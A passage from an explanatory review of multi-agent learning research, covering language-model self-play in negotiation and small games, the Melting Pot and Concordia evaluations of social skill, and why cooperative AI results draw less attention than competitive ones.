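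Bard and colleagues proposed a test for this ability in 2019. An agent would watch ten games between copies of its future partner and then take the place of one of them. Researchers could make the test harder by showing fewer games or choosing partners with more elaborate conventions. The agents would create that difficulty themselves only if teams had a reason to keep inventing conventions after their old ones worked. A rival team that listened to their hints would give them one, since teammates would have to understand each other while preventing the rival from understanding them.

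## Language models trained on cooperative and competitive games

Hanabi and hide-and-seek differ in much more than their payoffs, so comparing their results can't show whether cooperation or competition teaches agents more. A fairer test would change only the rewards within the same game. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) came close to this with language models. Four later projects used games to improve language models' general reasoning, and three of them trained only on zero-sum games.

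### One negotiation, three sets of rewards

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to them, and can earn at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they claim. If the two lists together account for every item exactly once, each player scores the value of the items they claimed. Otherwise both get zero.

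Liao and colleagues set each player's reward to X + λY, where X is the player's own points and Y is the other player's. The game is cooperative when λ is 1, semi-competitive when it is 0, and strictly competitive when it is −1.

Suppose Ana and Ben have one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 4 points to each of them. Ana also values each hat at 3, and Ben values each ball at 2. The table gives Ana's reward first.

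| Outcome | Points from items | Cooperative | Semi-competitive | Strictly competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the book and hats, Ben takes the balls | 10, 6 | 16, 16 | 10, 6 | 4, −4 |
| Ana takes the hats, Ben takes the book and balls | 6, 10 | 16, 16 | 6, 10 | −4, 4 |
| No valid deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the cooperative game, it doesn't matter who gets the book as long as the lists match. The semi-competitive game is mixed-motive because each player wants the book but would rather give it up than have no deal. In the strictly competitive game, whoever is behind would do better with no deal.

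A player who claims everything in the strictly competitive game can never fall behind. The lists then match only if the other player claims nothing, in which case the first player wins by 10. If both players claim everything, they never reach a deal, and neither can gain by changing strategy. This version is therefore a poor stand-in for a contest like Go, because its best strategy is simple and leaves little to learn.

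### Ten rounds of self-play

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is weak by present standards. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Two copies of the model played 500 games.
2. Each game produced two transcripts, one from each player's side, with that player's reward.
3. The experimenters kept the transcripts whose reward was above the average for the round.
4. They trained the model to imitate those transcripts.

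They repeated this for up to ten rounds and tested the models with crowd workers in 1,175 games. The table gives each score before training and its best value, and the rates of valid deals before training and after ten rounds.

| Measure | Cooperative | Semi-competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy | 0.7 to 12.1 | 0.4 to 5.8 |
| Highest possible average with a copy | 15 | 7.5 |
| Average score with people | 4.6 to 11.6 | 0.8 to 4.9 |
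| Valid deals with a copy | 6.8% to 91.0% | 6.8% to 96.4% |
| Valid deals with people | 32.7% to 64.0% | 13.3% to 76.5% |

The cooperative scores are much higher largely because those players had more points to win. Playing with a copy of itself, the cooperative model reached 81 percent of the highest possible average score, and the semi-competitive model reached 77 percent. Cooperative self-play therefore worked about as well as self-play with partly conflicting interests. The cooperative model also remained useful to people, unlike the Hanabi agents that developed private codes.

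Liao and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Ten rounds may be too few for two copies of a model to develop habits that other players don't share. And because a language model learned from the writing of many people, playing with a copy of itself may resemble playing with a varied population.

Most of the improvement came from completing more deals rather than negotiating better ones. Before training, the model often invented items, contradicted itself or submitted lists that didn't match. Only about 34 of the first 500 games ended in a deal, and the average score was below 1, so almost any deal passed the filter. The first round could therefore teach the model how to finish a game but not much about how to bargain.

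Over cooperative training, deals between copies of the model became about thirteen times as frequent, while the average value of a deal rose from roughly 10 points to 13. When the researchers excluded games without a deal, scores in semi-competitive games with people no longer rose with training. After training, only 49 percent of those games ended in a division where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

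Self-play was also unnecessary for most of the cooperative gain. In a separate test, the experimenters trained GPT-3.5 on cooperative games that GPT-4 had played with itself. This brought GPT-3.5's score to 11.3 with a copy of itself and 11.0 with people. Later rounds of self-play raised these scores to only 11.4 and 11.7.

Scores in the main experiment also stopped improving early. They had levelled off or fallen by the tenth round, and the cooperative model's score with people had already begun to decline. The cause may be the training method more than cooperation, because a model trained to imitate its own better games is rarely exposed to strategies it doesn't already use.

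The payoffs affected how the models talked. Conversations grew longer in the cooperative game, where models often told each other exactly what every item was worth to them. In the semi-competitive game, conversations grew shorter and the models' vocabulary shrank. Long messages sometimes caused problems, because some people didn't read them in full and then submitted lists that didn't match.

### A private code in a zero-sum game

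The strictly competitive models got better at completing deals with copies of themselves, but they did not improve in the 100 games they played against GPT-4 after each round. About 95 percent of their preliminary games with people ended without a deal.

The cause was the zero-sum models' habit of listing the items the other player should receive. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that she will take the hats and he will take the book and balls. If both list the other's share, the lists don't overlap and the deal goes through, but each player receives the wrong items. If only Ana does this, both lists contain the book and balls, and the deal fails. The models had developed a private convention much like those of the Hanabi agents.

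The training procedure helps explain this. One player's gain was the other's loss, so the average reward was always zero and at most one player's transcript from each game could beat it. To get enough examples, Liao and colleagues also kept games in which the players reached a deal and both scored zero, so the filter favoured deals that players had no incentive to make.

One would also expect few deals between two players who both claim everything, so a low rate of deals doesn't by itself show poor play. The experiment is fair evidence that cooperative self-play can work, but little evidence of how it compares with a well-designed contest. The guarantees for zero-sum self-play don't cover a model that imitates filtered transcripts instead of looking for the best reply to its opponent.

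### Simple games as practice in reasoning

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three zero-sum games to see whether this would help them with unrelated problems. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation, a game in which players trade resources they value differently. One network played both sides, and each side received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

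The training method subtracts the recent average result for the same game and player position from each new result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.2, a win counts as 0.8 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.2 instead of −1. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on other tasks fell.

The next table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

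| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for all five models, but the gains were large only for the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have brought out abilities that the base models already had, as other kinds of training can.

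The small size of the games supports this explanation. Kuhn Poker has three cards, one for each player and one that stays hidden, and neither player can add more than one chip to the opening stake. Training on this game alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0 to 43.4, almost as much as training on all three. A game this small soon runs out of new strategies to learn. The model may instead have benefited from practising widely useful habits, such as going through the possible cases one by one. Liu and colleagues found this habit in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions late in training.

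An adapting opponent still seems to have mattered. A model trained against a fixed version of Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Training against random moves didn't help. Self-play models won 50 to 52 percent of games against versions of themselves from 16 updates earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent got harder to beat as the model improved, but a population that cycled through the same strategies could produce the same win rates.

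### Judging the reasoning as well as the result

A win doesn't show which parts of a player's reasoning would be useful elsewhere. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same three games but had GPT-4 rate the reasoning. One rating, φ, runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for abstract reasoning. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The training signal becomes φA + 0.2ψ, where A is the result minus the average.

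A win with A = 0.8 counts as 1.0 if both ratings are at their highest, and as 0 if both are 0. The same multiplication applies to losses, so after a loss the φ term discourages abstract reasoning more strongly than a game-specific hunch.

Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 10 to 20 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, and from 3.3 to 13.3 percent on the 2025 contest. Each year's set has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to three problems. Part of the training signal came from GPT-4, so the opponent accounts for only some of the improvement.

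When Feng and colleagues reran the earlier method using its published code, the model's score on another contest, the AMC, fell from 50 percent before training to 45 percent after. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 percent on that test. The gains from zero-sum self-play are therefore less certain than a single table of results suggests.

### More games, and a larger share for imitation

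Li, Zhang and colleagues (*GAMESMITH*, 2026) had language models write 26 new zero-sum games. Fixed code controlled the rewards and hidden information, so the models could change only the rules of play. A second model rewrote each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions gave different results. They expanded the collection to 336 variants by varying the games' rules and size and the way positions were written.

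In training, the models first imitated games that a larger model had played with itself, then played against copies of themselves. The table shows average scores on 13 reasoning tests. The models in the three imitation columns trained on the same amount of text from the same larger model.

| Model | Before training | Imitation, three original games | Imitation, problems other than games | Imitation, larger set of games | Larger set, then self-play |
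|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Self-play contributed between 3 and 16 percent of the total gain, depending on the model. Most of the rest seems to have come from the larger model's written reasoning. When the experimenters removed that reasoning and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8. Ordinary logic and math problems were nearly as useful as games for three models and more useful for the fourth.

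The results also give some support to the varied-tasks view. With the number of recorded games held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 when trained on four families of games and 63.5 when trained on 23. Beyond about 1,000 recorded games, adding more from the same families made little difference. But every family was zero-sum, so the experiment doesn't show whether including some cooperative games would have helped more.

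### Hanabi alongside poker and tic-tac-toe

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) included a cooperative game, Mini Hanabi, which has eight cards in two colours and a maximum score of 4. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi, and another copy on all three. Both partners in Mini Hanabi were learning, whereas the small model that Ramesh and colleagues trained on Hanabi learned only from a fixed set of rated moves.

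The three specialist models each had 200 updates, with 128 records of play per update. Of the four projects, this one comes closest to comparing payoff types at equal compute, though the games differ in more than payoffs and the researchers didn't equalise the amount of text. They then gave the models seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge in three settings: working alone, taking part in a debate between models, and solving problems with other copies.

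| Training | Alone | Debate | Joint problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games help most with debate and cooperative games with joint work. The debate scores fit this, but in joint problem-solving the poker model scored the same as the Hanabi model. The differences are also small. One of the seven tests was the 2024 AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points and changes the overall average by about half a point. These results give no clear reason to prefer competition, since the cooperative game improved the model in every setting by about as much as the competitive ones did.

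The researchers also trained a model on the two competitive games without Hanabi. It scored 80.3 in joint problem-solving, compared with 82.2 for the model trained on all three games. They infer that cooperative games are necessary and don't merely provide more data, but they don't report giving the two models equal amounts of training. The model trained only on poker scored 81.5, so adding tic-tac-toe apparently lowered the score by 1.2 points, not much less than the 1.9 points lost by leaving out Hanabi.

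Their Hanabi scores raise the same doubt. The untrained model earned 30 percent of the possible points in Mini Hanabi, and the Hanabi specialist earned 56 percent. The tic-tac-toe specialist earned 50 percent and the poker specialist 45 percent without practising a cooperative game. Yet the model trained on both competitive games earned only 24 percent. Separate training runs may vary enough to produce such a reversal. If so, one run of each kind can't show which payoffs models learn more from.

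Much of what carried over from tic-tac-toe to Hanabi may have been basic competence, as in Deal or No Deal. Training penalised long answers because a model that exceeded the length limit lost the game. When Yuan and colleagues removed this penalty from tic-tac-toe training, the share of Mini Hanabi games lost to overlong answers rose from 10 to 20 percent, and the score fell from 50 to 38 percent.

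The paper also describes a more social skill. In Hanabi, the model learned to infer why a partner had given a hint. In joint problem-solving, it pointed out that a partner had left out the agreed word for ending the conversation and raised the possibility that the partner was unsure of the answer. This example is suggestive but doesn't show how often the skill helped.

### Methods built for wins and losses

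A training method can favour one kind of game. Hanabi awards points throughout the game, and a hint may earn nothing until a partner acts on it. Yuan and colleagues therefore credit each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards, minus the average. If a team plays cards successfully on turns 2 and 6, then before subtracting the average, the first two turns get two points each, the next four get one each, and later turns get none.

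With the method from Liu and colleagues on the same three games, the Mini Hanabi score fell from 54 to 25 percent, and the score on a larger version that the models had not practised fell from 37 to 6 percent. Anyone who had tried cooperative games with only that method might have concluded that models learn little from cooperation.

The effect of training against a partner that adapts is also clearer for competitive games. A tic-tac-toe model that trained against a fixed expert did better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. A poker model that trained against a fixed expert scored zero on every game except poker. Yuan and colleagues did not run this comparison for the Hanabi specialist, so it is unknown whether its partner also had to keep learning.

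### Why researchers chose zero-sum games

Li and colleagues give three reasons for using zero-sum games. The rules determine the reward, so nobody has to mark the answers. Self-play produces unlimited data. The opponent improves along with the learner, which creates a curriculum. Liu and colleagues give similar reasons and name cooperative games as a possible next step.

The first two advantages also apply to cooperative games. In Hanabi, for example, the rules determine the score, and copies of a model can play any number of times. A teammate in self-play also improves along with the learner, so the third advantage must depend on how that improvement affects the rewards.

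In an evenly matched contest without draws, wins and losses stay equally common however good the players become. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, the average reward is 0 and every result differs from it by 1. In a cooperative game, the players' scores rise together. Once every game of Mini Hanabi earns 4 points, no result differs from the average and the model has nothing more to learn from the score. The same can happen in small competitive games such as tic-tac-toe, where perfect players always draw. In poker, the cards keep the results varied, but between perfect players this variation reflects luck.

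None of the four later projects used mixed-motive games, so they leave out the cases that matter most to the argument about social dilemmas. Researchers could compare payoffs directly by adapting Deal or No Deal so that players take turns picking items instead of agreeing on a division. Neither player could then block the outcome, so the strictly competitive version would be a real contest. Cooperative players would have to show each other what they value, strictly competitive players would have to work out what to take from each other, and semi-competitive players would have some reason to do both. Researchers could give each version the same amount of training, repeat every run several times, and include a frozen partner as a control. Tests with new partners and on unrelated problems would then show which payoffs led to the most learning.

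## Melting Pot and the measurement of social skill

In a competitive game, researchers can measure progress by playing new agents against old ones. Progress is harder to measure in a social dilemma, because an agent's reward depends heavily on its partners. A free-rider with generous partners can earn far more than a capable cooperator with selfish ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing every agent with the same unfamiliar partners.

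The 2019 manifesto treated other learners as a source of new training problems. Melting Pot uses them for testing, because designers can create a new test by changing the other players instead of building another game.

### How a test works

Each test, or scenario, combines a game with a set of partners. The game, called the substrate, includes the map, the objects and the rules. The partners, called the background population, are fixed, pretrained agents known as bots. The agents under test are called the focal population.

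Researchers can train their agents in the substrate for a long time, but the agents first meet the bots in the test and aren't trained further once it starts. The score averages the focal players' total rewards and leaves out the bots'. With m focal players, it is (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)/m, where Rᵢ is the total reward of focal player i.

The first release had 21 games and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. The games ranged from zero-sum to common-payoff. In some scenarios a few bots join a majority of focal agents, and in others a few focal agents join a majority of bots and have to adapt to the bots' behavior. Another test uses no bots and fills every seat with copies of one agent from the focal population, which exposes agents that rely on others to do the work.

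Designers train the bots by rewarding them for particular events, such as cleaning, and sometimes combine the learned behaviours with a short script. One bot, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning. The designers then watch each bot play 10 to 30 games and reject any that don't behave as intended.

### Free-riding among cleaners

Melting Pot includes a seven-player version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup, in which each apple is worth 1 point. In one scenario, three focal agents join four bots that clean and rarely eat, so a focal agent does best by eating. In another scenario, four focal agents join three bots that only eat, so the focal agents have to do all the cleaning.

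Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, which had done very well on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for multi-agent games. They trained a selfish version of each on the agent's own reward and a prosocial version on the group's average reward. For comparison, they added an agent that moves at random and an "exploiter", an A3C agent trained directly on the test scenario for its own reward. The table gives average apples per focal player.

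| Other players | Focal players | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in training | 7 | 0 | 188.6 | – | 0.1 |
| None, with seven copies of one agent | 7 | 0 | 13.5 | – | 0 |
| Four bots that clean | 3 | 330.6 | 354.5 | 722.6 | 69.1 |
| Three bots that only eat | 4 | 0 | 28.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four bots that take turns, cleaning first | 3 | 181.3 | 185.1 | 385.9 | 32.3 |
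| Two bots that clean if at least two others do | 5 | 134.4 | 271.7 | 256.1 | 42.0 |

The selfish OPRE agents earned nothing when they played together, because none of them cleaned the river. When placed with four cleaners, they averaged 331 apples each, nearly as many as the prosocial V-MPO agents. A researcher who saw only that scenario would think the two policies were about equally good.

The prosocial agents had a different weakness. They averaged 189 apples in training but only 13.5 when every player was a copy of the same agent. Training had apparently produced specialists, some of which cleaned while others ate, and a group with only one type could not collect many apples.

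A high score also doesn't mean that an agent is cooperative, since free-riding earns the most reward when four bots do the cleaning. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the bots' rewards too. On average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones.

### When training scores mislead

V-MPO did best on average across all scenarios, followed by OPRE and then A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, but V-MPO did better than the other two in competitive ones.

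Prosocial agents did worse than selfish agents overall, although they were the only ones to learn much in Cleanup. The Stag Hunt shows how a prosocial agent can look better in training than it is. In Melting Pot's eight-player version, agents collect resources that commit them to hunting either stag or hare. Hunting stag gives a high reward only if the partner does the same, while hunting hare is safe.

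| Partners | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE |
|---|---|---|
| Those from training | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Seven bots that hunt stag | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Seven bots that hunt hare | 26.4 | 2.4 |

Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents trained only with cooperators and never learned to deal with anyone else. This accounts for the prosocial agents' poor result among hare hunters. But they also earned less than half as much as selfish agents among stag hunters, where cooperating was the right choice, so they must also have depended on other habits of their training partners.

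A result from King of the Hill, in which two teams of four fight over a central area, bears on the case for competition. Against one set of bots, V-MPO agents trained only by self-play averaged 628 points. The exploiter, which trained against those same bots, averaged −991, no better than random play. Leibo and colleagues suggest that self-play gave the agents a gentler curriculum. But the exploiter used a different algorithm, A3C, and A3C agents trained by self-play averaged −895, only slightly better than the exploiter. A gentler curriculum therefore helped little without V-MPO.

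### A larger suite and a different ranking

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and added games in which players have different roles. They trained each algorithm three times per game, up from once in the original study.

The ranking changed in 2022, when A3C, renamed ACB, came first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component that puts rewards of different sizes on a common scale. All three methods had it in 2022, but only V-MPO had it in 2021. They warn against treating the results as a definitive ranking, since they did not tune each method carefully. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but this time they did best in the Stag Hunt. The earlier result for that game may therefore not hold for other agents or bots.

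The agents did little better than random with unfamiliar partners in several groups of games, including a cooking game and a version of capture the flag. Agapiou and colleagues describe the benchmark as "far from a solved problem".

Both studies convert results to a scale on which the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1, with random play and the exploiter meant to mark the two ends. These scores can be misleading. In the 2021 Cleanup results, prosocial V-MPO agents score 0.44 for collecting 355 apples alongside the four cleaners, because the exploiter collected 723. They score 1 for collecting 28 apples alongside the three free-riders, because no other agent did better. In a 2022 game called Coins, every algorithm appeared to do well only because random play did so badly, and none had learned to cooperate.

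Skilled partners can also hide an agent's lack of skill. In one of the 2021 cooking scenarios, a single focal agent joins three bots that can cook. Agents that had earned nothing in training scored between 125 and 212 in this scenario, and random play scored 199. In one scenario from their own cooking tests, Agapiou and colleagues found that random play beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the bots' way.

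### A contest for language agents

Melting Pot was the basis of a contest in 2023, and the Concordia contest of 2024 applied the approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each of the 25 teams that submitted a final agent wrote code around the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using a stronger model. The code could give an agent a memory, for example, or have it assess other players before acting.

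The agents played five games in plain language. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. Another language model, acting as game master, decided what happened after each action. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, which makes free-riding less useful than in Melting Pot.

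Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones. The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly outperformed a simple baseline that tried to act rationally. Scores tended to be lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

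Several contestants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues accept that overfitting to these scenarios may partly explain the low scores. The scores may also reflect the limits of a small model that sometimes lost track of its goals.

The top five agents and the baseline then played one another in a final round. In both rounds, the organisers used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess that ranks players by their results relative to others.

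| Agent | Rating on new scenarios | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that led on the new scenarios switched between several personalities to suit its opponents, but it came last in the final. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground among the other agents while considering its own expected profit. Other ways of combining the results also ranked taehun_cgcal first, but ranked the earlier leader fourth.

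Chance may explain part of this reversal. Under the usual Elo formula, an agent rated D points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their games. The former leader's 24-point advantage over the eventual winner corresponds to a win rate of 53 percent, so the two had been almost level. The winner's 128-point lead in the final corresponds to 68 percent. Playing well with the organisers' characters was therefore a poor guide to playing well with other strong entrants, at least for this agent.

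### Unfamiliar rules

Melting Pot agents know the rules of the game before they meet the bots. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the map and the hidden rules from one episode to the next. Both stay the same for the five trials in an episode, each up to 400 steps long, so agents can apply what they learn in one trial to the next. They can't talk to one another, but each keeps notes for itself.

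In OpenCleanup, agents have to discover how to clean. They pick up tools of four kinds, and their last two pickups, in order, form one of 16 combinations. Seven of these combinations each have a different cleaning effect, which allows 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness affect both its reward and how fast it grows back, and these effects also change between episodes.

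Guo and colleagues tested eight language models in teams of five copies, with three episodes of each game. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In OpenCleanup, its return jumped after the first trial and stayed high. Almost every other model also improved in the second trial, but several models' returns then drifted back down. Agents discovered nearly all of their tool combinations in the first two trials.

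Although the agents knew the rules, they did not settle who would clean the river in OpenCleanup, and the work fell to fewer and fewer of them. In OpenHarvest, every team eventually used up the apples. Even the strongest model, which wrote about the dilemma in its notes, failed to escape it. When different models played together, one cooperative agent could keep the river in OpenCleanup clean enough, though doing so lowered its own return, but no single agent could save the apples in OpenHarvest.

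These results cast doubt on whether varied tasks are enough to teach cooperation. The agents adapted to unfamiliar worlds but not to sharing them. The evidence is limited, because the models' weights never changed and each model saw only three sets of rules per game. Training on thousands of such worlds might have a different effect.

### What each score measures

The tests differ in whether the agents face unfamiliar rules, unfamiliar partners or both.

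| Score | New rules? | New partners? |
|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot, training return | No | No |
| Melting Pot, scenarios with bots | No | Yes |
| Concordia, public scenarios | No, once a team has practised on them | No, for the same reason |
| Concordia, new scenarios | Partly, as new versions of the same five games | Yes |
| Concordia, final round | Partly | Yes, the other finalists |
| OpenSocialJax, teams of one model | Yes | No |
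| OpenSocialJax, mixed teams | Yes | Yes |

Only the first row is strictly a training return, because nobody trained the language models on the games in OpenSocialJax. Their scores in teams of five copies of one model are still weak evidence of how they would play with strangers, since the copies share the same habits. Playing a Melting Pot game doesn't by itself test generalisation either. Gallego's automated researcher, for example, raised scores in Cleanup without any strangers taking part.

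### Fixed bars and rising ones

Testing agents against a fixed set of bots could detect some escalation. Agapiou and colleagues saved copies of their agents at intervals during training and tested each copy in the scenarios. If a group's test scores kept rising after its training return had levelled off, that would show the group was still gaining social skill.

However, tests against bots can measure only the skills the bots respond to. An agent that invented a new way to make promises would gain nothing from it among bots that ignore promises. Once an agent had found the best response to every bot, its scores would stop rising, even if its dealings with other learners kept getting more sophisticated.

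Designers can test for skills that current agents lack. One Melting Pot game has orchards with two entrances, so two agents have to guard each orchard and trust each other not to overharvest. Existing agents had trouble learning this, so Leibo and colleagues made suitable partners by penalising bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then guarded one entrance and picked apples only on its own side. An agent that understood trust could work with these bots, even though the bots didn't understand it themselves. Someone still had to think of the skill first, so the problem problem remains.

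Opponents that keep learning would make the test harder without a designer having to change it. Leibo and colleagues plan something similar, using better agents to create new background populations as methods improve. Scores from before and after such a change would not be comparable, because the test would have become harder.

An Elo rating doesn't solve this by itself. The ratings in both rounds of the Concordia contest average 1500, as they would in any pool where players start at 1500 and one player's gain is another's loss. The winner rose from fourth place to first between the rounds, although its rating fell by three points. If every agent in a closed pool improved equally, no rating would change.

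For Elo ratings to rise with skill, old agents have to stay in the pool. If each new generation beats the one before it 64 percent of the time, a difference of 100 points, the third generation would be rated 200 points above the first and should beat it 76 percent of the time. Researchers can test this by having the two play each other. If the third generation loses, the population is cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, rather than improving.

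Cooperation complicates this method because better partners, unlike better opponents, often make a game easier. In Cleanup, an agent playing at random earned almost nothing with other random players but 69 apples among the four cleaners. An agent's returns could therefore rise from generation to generation even if it learned nothing. To separate an agent's skill from its partners', researchers would have to put old and new agents in the same seat, with the same partners, and compare their returns.

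The partners would also have to become more demanding. Two of the 2021 Cleanup scenarios suggest how. In both, six focal agents play with one bot. The first bot cleans if at least one other player does, and the second waits until at least two do. Prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 250.5 apples with the first bot and 224.7 with the second, and selfish OPRE agents averaged 76.8 and 34.0. But the scores of random players fell too, from 29.0 to 18.4, and the more demanding bot makes the most efficient division of labour impossible. A lower score can therefore mean that a partner reduces how many apples players can collect, rather than that working with it takes more skill.

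To build a rising scale, researchers would need evidence that each new partner rewards a skill that earlier ones didn't. They could get it by training fresh agents with the new partner and checking whether those agents outperform agents trained only with the old ones. Testing the fresh agents with the old partners would then show whether they had added to their skills or replaced them. The scale would also have to count the partners' own rewards, because otherwise agents could score higher by getting better at exploiting their partners.

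## Why cooperation has produced fewer celebrated results

Most of the famous results in multi-agent learning come from games with a winner and a loser. Five of these results drew wide attention between 2016 and 2022.

| Game and program | Payoffs | Human yardstick | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo (2016) | Zero-sum, two players | Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his time | Won 4–1 |
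| Poker, Libratus (2017) | Zero-sum, two players | Four leading professionals | Won over 120,000 hands |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar (2019) | Zero-sum, two players | Ranked players on the game's public server | Rated above 99.8 percent of them |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five (2019) | Zero-sum between two teams of five, with shared interests inside each | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2–0 |
| Diplomacy, Cicero (2022) | Seven rivals who need one another as allies | People in an online league | Top 10 percent of those who played more than one game |

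No purely cooperative game has produced a result as famous as AlphaGo. Hanabi is the nearest candidate. Programs that play it with copies of themselves average about 24 out of 25 points, but they received much less news coverage.

OpenAI Five, the system that played Dota 2, did learn to cooperate. Copies of one network controlled the five players, and each player's reward was (1 − τ)r + τm, where r was its own reward, m was the team's average, and τ was a setting between 0 and 1 that the designers called "team spirit". They raised τ during training, so the players learned mostly from their own results at first and worked for the team by the end. Yet people remember OpenAI Five for beating the champions, and few count it as a success for cooperation.

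Four explanations could account for the difference in record, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Weaker pressure to improve | Cooperating agents stall while they still have much to gain, and a rival would restart them |
| Harder learning | Scores fall as teams grow, and recover when agents get clearer information about their own contribution |
| No champion to beat and no single number to raise | Agents make real progress that few people notice |
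| Less research effort and money | The gap narrows when laboratories spend as much on cooperation |

### Whether a rival makes the difference

OpenAI Five is good evidence that agents trained through competition can keep improving with more training. The version that beat OG had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. It won 99.9 percent of its games against the previous summer's version, which had played about 10,000 years.

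Small language games don't show the same advantage. In Deal or No Deal, for example, cooperative self-play worked about as well as semi-competitive self-play. Both versions may have been too small for a lack of pressure to matter, so a better test would use a cooperative task with far more to learn.

### Multi-Agent Craftax

*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) turns the single-player game Craftax into such a task. A player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through nine levels of increasingly dangerous enemies. A successful run takes tens of thousands of steps, whereas games in most cooperative benchmarks last fewer than a thousand.

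One version, Craftax-MA, puts several players with the same abilities into one world. The other, Craftax-Coop, has three players with different roles. Only the Miner can make pickaxes, only the Forager can collect food and water, and only the Warrior can make the better swords. To make a stone sword, for example, the Warrior has to request stone, and the Miner has to hand it over within ten steps.

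Players earn a reward the first time they complete each achievement in a game, and by default the whole team shares it. The main method was MAPPO, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams. During training, one network receives every player's observations and estimates how well the team is doing, while each player chooses actions using only its own observations.

After a billion steps in Craftax-MA, MAPPO had earned less than 15 percent of the maximum reward at every team size. With a shared reward, the average return per player fell as teams grew. The decline was smaller when each player received only its own reward, which suggests that part of the problem was credit assignment, or working out whose actions earned the reward.

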